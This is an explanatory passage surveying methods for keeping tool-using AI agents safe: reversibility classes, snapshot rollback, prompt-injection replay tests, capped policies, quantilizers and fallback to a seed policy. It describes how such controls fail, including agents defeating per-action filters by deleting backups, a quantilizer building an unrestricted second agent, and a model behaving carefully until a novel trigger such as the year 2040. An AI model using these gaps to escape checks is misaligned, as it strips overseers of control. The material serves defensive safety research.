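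| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
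| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without authorisation |

R0 and R1 together form the proposed seed set. An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The agent already has permission to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

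A log of old prices meets the first condition but not the second if the agent is not allowed to edit the price list. If the list is on a public website, the third condition fails as soon as a customer reads it.

A call's class can depend on preparation. After running `echo done > notes.txt`, the agent can restore the file's old contents if software saved a private copy first. Waghmare and Sufi allow an engineer to lower a call's class when such a copy is made, if the software confirms the copy before the call runs. Their classifier checks for the confirmation but does not make the copy or test whether it is complete. It puts any call it does not recognise into R4.

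### How many tools qualify

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol. Sufi then reviewed a sample of the ratings with help from an AI system:

| Class | Tools in registry | Tools rated in review | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 (62.1%) | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 (5.8%) | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 (3.4%) | 16 | 5 |
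| R3 | 39 (7.3%) | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 (21.5%) | 34 | 30 |

The seed set contains 68% of the tools, but most of the tools in it only read. Of the 203 tools that change something, the registry lists 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible. Allowing restorable actions therefore adds little to a seed that permits only reading, at least for these tools and without extra backups.

In the review, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. This 51% match rate does not measure the registry's accuracy, because nobody knows which ratings are correct. Sufi, one of the registry study's two authors, approved 139 of the ratings in batches after the AI system proposed them. At least one proposal was wrong because the AI system overlooked a browser tool's option to write its output to a file.

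The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, and disagreement was common in those classes. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would give a match rate of about 74%. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The registry generally ignores notifications that a change happens to trigger, but a reviewer who counts them as disclosure will choose a higher class.

The results for R1 are still a warning, because the proposal depends on that class and the review moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1 to a higher class. An engineer who wants to use R1 as the initial safe set would need to test each undo procedure on the system where the agent will work.

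Tool makers can label their own tools, for example as "read-only" or "destructive", but these labels are not enough to decide which actions can be undone either. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into classes, 118 of 481 comparable tools received a different class from the one in the registry. For 20 tools, the makers' labels would have allowed a call without approval where the registry required approval.

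### What the classes changed in recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, to see where their software would have required approval. The runs came from AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection, and τ²-bench, which tests customer service agents. The software requires approval before any call in R2 or above. It also moves a call to R4 if the agent has already read data and the call could send data out, unless the destination is on an allowlist.

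An attack had succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the action responsible. The table compares their software with a simpler rule that asks before every write:

| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility Classes, with web pages treated as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

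The classes stopped 11 more attacks than the simpler rule only because they treated a web request as a possible leak, which it can be if the address contains private data. Without that precaution, they stopped the same number of attacks as the simpler rule and required only four fewer approval requests. The improvement therefore came from tracking what the agent had read, and distinguishing reversible from irreversible writes made almost no difference.

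The full system did not reduce the number of requests overall, although its designers had hoped it would. In 21 harmless runs in a simulated Slack workspace, requests rose from 34 to 47, while they fell slightly in the office tasks. The replay cannot show how many attacks a user would have refused, and Anthropic's planted-command study suggests that people may approve many of them.

### When an undo erases somebody else's work

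Suppose an agent makes a mistaken change to the first paragraph of a shared document, and a colleague then corrects the second. To undo the agent's change, the software restores the copy it saved before that change. This returns the whole document to its earlier state, so the colleague's correction is lost too.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this case with three ways of undoing an edit. The first always restores the saved copy. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's change.

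| After the agent's edit | Restore the copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Undoes the edit | Undoes the edit | Undoes the edit |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Undoes the edit and keeps the colleague's work |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

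Databases have the same problem. In one test, the agent created a table and somebody later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state, but it also destroyed the new row. A check that compared only the original and final states would have passed this as a perfect recovery.

In another test, the software recorded a value in a database before the agent changed it. The undo command restored the old value only if the agent's value was still there, so it did not overwrite a later change to the same row. The command still worked when somebody had changed a different row, and it left that row alone.

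In Git, the usual way to undo the latest commit (a saved set of changes) is to move the project back by one commit. If a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, this removed the contributor's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

An action can therefore move into a less reversible class after it has run. An edit that the agent could reverse at noon may need a person's judgment an hour later, much as "cancel" on the file server stops working once the deletion has started. An abstract state for this kind of seed would have to record whether anyone has changed or used the result since. The engineer could instead avoid the problem by giving the agent a copy that nobody else edits.

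### Two other ways to judge reversibility

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use reversibility to handle users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes, which roughly match Waghmare and Sufi's except that there is no separate class for actions that are hard to recover from. They conclude that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". If a new instruction conflicts with a reversible action, the agent can undo the action with little penalty. If it conflicts with a compensable action, there is always some penalty, and if it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy it. The proof is short because these results follow directly from the definitions of the classes.

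Zhai and colleagues' algorithm looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, and returns to the step before it. In one test, the user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal. The agent kept eight earlier steps, compensated for the proposal and made a new plan. In the main experiment, the algorithm scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps. Starting from scratch scored 3.17 and discarded an average of 11.41.

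These figures measure how well the agent adapts and are only weak evidence about safety. The tools were simulated, and the researchers had labelled each one in advance. The labels are also better suited to studying adaptation than to choosing a seed set. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended message to an outsider as irreversible because the recipient may already have read it. A correction may be enough if the email named the wrong restaurant, but it cannot help if the email contained a customer's medical history.

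Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, search for an undo procedure before the agent acts. A person first writes down which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes a change, the software uses these rules and the current records to assemble a sequence of steps that should undo it. Each step receives a score between 0 and 1. For a step that only compensates, the score is

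score = confidence in the rule × (1 − share lost)

If the confidence is 0.9 and a cancellation loses 10% of the value, the score is 0.81. If it loses 20%, the score is 0.72. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.80 or no complete sequence exists.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. They measured how well the agents completed tasks, but not how much harm POLAR prevented. Average scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1 on airline tasks. The two models with the highest scores on those tasks did worse with POLAR in five of their six combinations. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

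The gains may have come from blocking changes in general. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline rules contained no exact inverses, so this version blocked almost every change. It still raised the score by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The researchers never ran the undo sequences to see whether they worked.

### Making local work reversible with snapshots

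The registry's R1 class was small partly because most tools do not save the state they change. Software around the agent can save it instead, without interpreting the agent's commands. YoloFS, the file system introduced in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots as the agent works, so the agent can inspect what each command changed and return to an earlier state.

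In 11 tasks where a command did hidden damage, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses snapshots to judge commands by their effects. Its system, Caper, runs each command in a container (an isolated environment) with no network access. A language model then reads a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the container keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

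This helps when the text of a command does not reveal its effects. For example, `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary build files and rebuilds a program. But the project's settings determine what `clean` deletes, and in one of Wu and colleagues' examples it deletes the source code. A filter that checks only the command would give the same result for both projects. Caper could also distinguish an `echo done > notes.txt` that does no harm from one that erases 1,000 lines, because it checks the file before and after.

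On 682 coding tasks from SABER, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of six other systems. In a second test, Wu and colleagues hid the harm inside tools that the agent had been asked to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the other systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks with harmless tools.

Some harm remained even though the software could have reversed every local change. A snapshot helps only if somebody decides to restore it, and Caper's language model sometimes approved a harmful result. Agents also often miss their own mistakes. Of the public reports in the YoloFS study where the agent's reaction was known, 68% describe an agent that carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

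The snapshots also have to be out of the agent's reach. Suppose a folder contains a file and its backup. The agent could undo deleting the backup by copying the file, and it could undo overwriting the file by restoring the backup. But an agent that deletes the backup and overwrites the file loses the original contents. A filter that checks each action separately, without updating its record of what still exists, would allow both.

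When snapshots are protected and the agent has no network access, an engineer can vouch for a large initial safe set of local actions, as with the sandboxed copy on the file server. The engineer has to trust only the container and the restore procedure.

### Effects that a snapshot cannot reverse

Restoring a container does not undo a sent email or a payment. In the YoloFS study, 40% of the public reports with a known outcome described irreversible harm. Many of these cases involved files without backups, which snapshots would have protected. Others involved leaked passwords, which snapshots cannot make secret again.

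Wu and colleagues suggest letting a container contact approved sites, such as those that supply software packages, because a rollback removes whatever the agent downloads. But the agent's requests can still leak data, for example through the web addresses they contain.

Delaying an action's outside effect can keep the action reversible for longer. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which software can roll back, from outside effects, which it must delay, audit or compensate for. An unsent email in an outbox is a local change, so an agent could write 20 emails and leave them there for the user to check. The initial safe set would then include drafting emails but not sending them.

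Rolling back can cause new harm. If an agent pays a bill and the software later restores a snapshot from before the payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a restored agent may word its request slightly differently, so the receiving system treats it as new. The record of outside effects therefore has to survive the rollback. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offered any way to roll back, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information had been corrupted.

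A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. If an agent removes a hospital's access to patient records and restores it 20 minutes later, a doctor may have treated a patient in the meantime without knowing about an allergy. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and availability in R3 even when the agent could undo them, and they warn that reversibility does not replace a judgment of how severe an action could be.

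Temporary damage matters much less on a private copy, because nobody depends on the copy. But the agent's work usually becomes useful only when somebody moves it out of the copy, by accepting the edits, publishing the code or sending the drafts. The person or program that approves the move then has to judge whether the result is safe, and may have to check hundreds of changes at once.

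## Using an existing policy as the safe starting point

A list of permitted or reversible actions requires somebody to judge each kind of action in advance. An engineer can avoid much of that work by starting from a policy with a good record, such as a program that has answered a company's support emails for a year without serious trouble. The engineer then limits how far a new policy may depart from the old one, and doesn't have to explain why each of the old policy's actions is harmless.

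### Capping the new policy

Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, starts with a safe policy and a new one that somebody has trained to perform better. In any situation, each policy gives every action a probability. An action's *likelihood ratio* is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The method sets a cap, β, and holds each action to at most β times its old probability:

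capped value = min(new probability, β × old probability)

The capped values add up to less than 1 when the cap has reduced any of them, so the method then rescales them. Suppose a support agent has three possible actions and β is 2:

| Action | Old policy | New policy | Ratio | Capped | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the manual | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Offer a discount | 0.08 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
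| Issue a refund | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Rescaling makes refunds almost three times as likely as under the old policy, which exceeds the cap of 2. A very small β reproduces the old policy, and a very large one reproduces the new policy.

A language model has too many possible actions to list in a table, so the software can use *rejection sampling* instead. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability β divided by the ratio, or always if the ratio is below β. In the example, it accepts every quotation from the manual but only 40% of the refunds. If it rejects an action, it draws again without running the rejected one. The accepted actions have exactly the rescaled probabilities.

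Unlike SafeOpt, this method doesn't need a measure of distance between commands. If the old policy writes `>` instead of `>>` once in 1,000 attempts, a cap of 2 limits the mistake to about 2 in 1,000 before rescaling, however similar the two commands look. But no cap allows an action that the old policy never takes.

### Choosing the cap from recorded actions

The user chooses a risk tolerance, α, which is the highest average rate of harm they will accept. The old policy must already be within this tolerance. The method also needs a record of the old policy's actions, each labeled with whether it broke the safety constraint.

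For each possible cap, the software weights every recorded action by the capped policy's probability for that action divided by the old policy's. It also adds an imaginary record for the next action, with the largest weight it can find and the worst possible outcome. It tries caps from smallest to largest until the weighted rate of harm would exceed α.

Suppose the record holds 99 actions, four of them harmful, and the tolerance is 10%. Under the old policy all the weights are 1, so the estimate is (4 + 1) / 100, or 5%. One cap doubles the weight of the harmful actions and slightly lowers the others. The estimate becomes (8 + 2) / 101, or 9.9%, which is within the tolerance. If the next cap raises the weight of the harmful actions to 2.5, the estimate is 12.3% and the software keeps the previous cap.

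Prinster and colleagues point out that a simpler method, estimating the risk of every cap and choosing the largest that looks safe, favours caps whose risk the data happen to understate. Their theorem accounts for this selection and limits the average harm to α plus an amount that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one record were different. The theorem uses exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so the practical version approximates them.

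Because of the imaginary record, the estimate for the old policy is 1/(*n* + 1) even if none of the *n* recorded actions did harm. Meeting a tolerance of 1% therefore requires at least 99 recorded actions, and meeting a tolerance of one in a million requires almost a million.

The guarantee is also an average over situations, so an agent could meet a 1% limit while failing every time in the rarest 1% of cases. The theorem assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, but an attacker using prompt injection deliberately creates situations that are rare in the record.

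### Experiments on claims, data and strings

The first of three main experiments by Prinster and colleagues tested only the statistical part of their method, without capping a policy. That part removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions and kept the average share of false claims among those left at or below each target from 0.5% to 10%.

In the second, a program chose which records to learn from in datasets about robot arms, aircraft noise and medical care. It began with 48 records and made ten more choices. The researchers had marked many of the unusual records as infeasible. The method held infeasible choices to the 20% target while the program's predictions improved. In some cases, the program predicted better with this limit than without it.

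The third experiment used a language model with only 14 million parameters to propose strings of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design. Without a cap on invalid strings, their share quickly rose above 80%, but the method kept it near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer tests on invalid strings.

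A tolerance of 60% makes sense when a violation only wastes a test, but not when it deletes a customer's files. None of the three experiments involved an agent that uses tools, and none of the violations changed what the system could safely do next.

### Quantilizers and the limit on expected harm

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a similar cap about a decade earlier. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Taylor's *quantilizer*, an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by how well it expects them to achieve its goal, then picks at random from the top few per cent. The distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action.

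A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of a trusted distribution makes each of those actions ten times as likely and never takes the others, so its expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. If a person's decisions cause an average of $1 of damage each, the decisions of a quantilizer based on that person cause at most $10 each on average. Picking from the top 1% raises the limit to $100. These limits hold even if the agent's goal gives no weight to the damage, and the harm reaches them only if all of it comes from the highest-ranked actions.

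Taylor's bound needs no labelled examples of harm, because it covers the worst case for where the harm lies. Conformal Policy Control uses labelled examples to find out where the harm lies, so it can often allow a larger departure from the existing policy for the same risk.

An agent could try to get around such a limit by building a second agent without one. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if it is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That is less reassuring for coding agents, which routinely write programs and start other agents as part of their work.

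### Handing control back to the seed policy

Wendl and colleagues use the old policy differently. Their method, SOOPER, lets a new policy explore freely until there is a risk that it will exceed a safety budget, then hands control to the seed policy. Before each action it checks whether

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come < budget

The second term covers the proposed action and everything after it, on the assumption that the seed policy takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has used 10. If the estimate for an action is 12, the total is 22 and the agent may go ahead. If the estimate is 18, the total is 28 and the seed policy acts instead. (The full calculation also discounts later costs.)

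The estimate comes from a learned model of how the system responds, with a penalty added wherever the model is uncertain. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the new policy can keep control for longer. The new policy trains inside the learned model, where a run ends as soon as the seed policy would have to take over. The new policy then receives only the reward that the seed policy is expected to earn, which encourages it to find safe routes that earn more.

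Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the budget. They assume that the seed policy meets the budget under every model of the system that was plausible at the start, and that the true system is among those models. The assumption also limits the seed policy's expected cost from every state, including states it would never enter on its own. Finally, the proof requires the system to respond smoothly to actions.

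In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained seed policies on altered versions of the machines and then let SOOPER learn on the unaltered ones. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five tasks and performed at least as well as every other method that did. The researchers also tested it on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres. Over five repetitions, it learned to earn about twice the seed policy's reward while staying within the budget throughout.

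The seed policy also helped the agent learn. In one task, a hand-written fallback that only braked kept the agent within the budget, but the agent learned more slowly than it did with the seed policy.

A software version could let a new model work until the risk grew too high and then switch to an older one. But the older model might take over partway through a database migration that it would never have started and can't finish. The race car also returned to a starting position between episodes. Most company servers have no equivalent reset, and Wendl and colleagues name learning without such resets as an unsolved problem.

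### Small departures over a long task

A support email may involve one decision, but a coding task can involve dozens, and their likelihood ratios multiply. If a new policy makes each of 50 steps in a harmful sequence 1.1 times as likely, the whole sequence becomes 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. A sequence that occurred once in 100,000 tasks could occur about once in 850. To keep the ratio for the whole task below 2, the engineer would have to limit the ratio for each step to about 1.014.

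The problem is worse for a language model because every token is a decision. A ratio of 1.001 per token compounds to about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. An engineer could count only the tool calls, but many different passages of reasoning can lead to the same call, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of reaching it through each passage. Prinster and colleagues assume that software can compute action probabilities exactly, and suggest estimating them where it can't.

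Even with a cap on the ratio for the whole task, old records become less informative as the policies diverge. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each a choice between two actions. The old policy chooses each action half the time, and the new one chooses the first action 70% of the time. The effective sample size of 10,000 recorded tasks would then be only about six. Conformal Policy Control would respond with a cap so small that the agent hardly departed from the old policy.

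Quantilizers have the same problem. An agent that picked from the top 10% at each of 50 steps would have a harm limit 10⁵⁰ times the original, which is too high to be useful. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to problems with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but the algorithm needs a finite list of states, as the viability kernel did for the file server.

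These methods therefore suit short tasks where people can tolerate mistakes. A ratio of 1.1 per step compounds to only 1.33 over three steps.

### How long a clean record has to be

A policy that has caused no harm so far may still cause it occasionally. If it causes harm with probability *p* on each task, and tasks are independent, the chance of *n* harmless tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* harmless tasks we can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

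After a thousand clean tasks, the rate of harmful tasks could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 3,000 a day on a service that handles a million tasks daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a company needs about three million clean runs. If it then allows a new policy to make harmful sequences 117 times as likely, it needs about 350 million clean runs of the old policy to support the same claim about the new one.

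A popular product could record three million tasks fairly quickly, but a person or program has to check them for harm. Claude Code's classifier, for example, missed 17% of overreaching actions in Anthropic's test. If a checker missed 17% of harmful runs at random, the company would need about 3.6 million runs instead of three million. A checker that always misses one kind of harm is a greater danger, because that harm would stay hidden however many runs the company checked.

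The policy's past runs also have to resemble its future work. Three million tasks on personal projects give little evidence about how the policy will behave on a hospital's servers, and runs recorded before an attack became common give little evidence about how it responds to that attack.

### Whether any language model qualifies

Prinster and colleagues require only that the old policy's average risk be at most α, and a user who knows little can choose a high α. A language model could therefore qualify as a seed policy for drafting support emails, where one poor reply in 100 may be acceptable, but fail to qualify for managing a production database.

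A company could record the commands of careful engineers and treat their behaviour as the trusted policy. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this to help. People may forget some possible failures when they write down an agent's goal, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves, so the failures they forget should be rare in their own behaviour.

But human records are small. A hundred engineers who each finish 20 tasks a working day would need about six years to complete three million. The engineers also can't supply the exact probability of each action, which the cap requires, so the company would have to train a model to imitate them.

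An earlier deployed model avoids both problems. It may have completed millions of tasks, and its owner can compute the probability of any text it might write. Its maker may also have assessed its risks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's deployed models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". But that judgement covered only the risk that a model's own misaligned actions could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, not everyday harm such as deleting the wrong folder. The evidence on everyday harm is less favourable. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, caused verified harm on 20.9% of the scored tasks in *V³AST-Bench*.

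### The trouble with a learned imitation

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to an imitation of a trusted person may not keep an advanced agent safe. Developers commonly train language models by rewarding good answers and penalising departures from an earlier model that only predicts text. They measure the departure with the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability of choosing an action and the earlier one's, averaged over the actions the new model chooses.

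The first difficulty is that the imitation differs from the person. Suppose an engineer never runs a certain command, but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.1% because of uncertainty about the engineer's behavior. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it. But the agent runs the command once in 1,000 decisions on average, so its divergence from the engineer is infinite.

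The main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred before. Consider two hypotheses about the engineer:

- The engineer is always careful.
- The engineer is careful until the server's clock first shows the year 2040, and then does whatever earns the most reward.

Both fit every recorded action equally well. An ideal predictor gives more weight to the first because it is simpler, but it can't rule out the second. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, it gets about a millionth of the weight. An agent with a total divergence allowance of about 20 bits could then behave normally until 2040 and pursue reward without restraint afterwards. The figure of 20 bits is only illustrative, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the allowance needed doesn't depend on how careful the engineer was or how long the agent runs.

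More data helps very little. It makes some simple new events familiar, but others remain, and the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A cap on each action is stricter than a total allowance. With β = 2, a one-in-a-million action would rise only to about two in a million before rescaling. But an agent that changed its behaviour gradually could still move far from the existing policy, since a ratio of 1.1 per step multiplies to a million after about 145 steps.

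The argument depends on substantial assumptions: an ideal predictor, a reward that is dangerous to nearly maximise, and an agent capable enough to do so. Cohen and colleagues say that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. But when they trained an agent with a penalty for departing from the language model Mixtral, the agent exploited the fact that Mixtral rarely gives simple behaviour a very low probability. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

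One proposal is to replace the ordinary imitator with one that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The agent would then avoid anything the person might not do, instead of being free to do anything the person might. Nobody yet has a practical version of this imitator, and a person would have to be available to answer it.

Using an earlier model as the seed policy removes the gap between a person and an imitation, because the engineer caps the new model against the same model that earned the record. The engineer still can't tell from that record how the earlier model would behave in new situations.

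### A model that is safe because it is weak

A seed policy's safety record is less useful if the policy was harmless only because it lacked the skill to do serious damage, since a more capable successor could do that damage. A tight cap on how far the successor can depart from the old model's behavior over a whole task would prevent this, but it would also suppress the new skills that made the successor worth using. A weak model is also a poor seed policy for SOOPER, because the seed policy has to take over when the new policy gets into difficulty, and a weak model may be unable to repair any harm.
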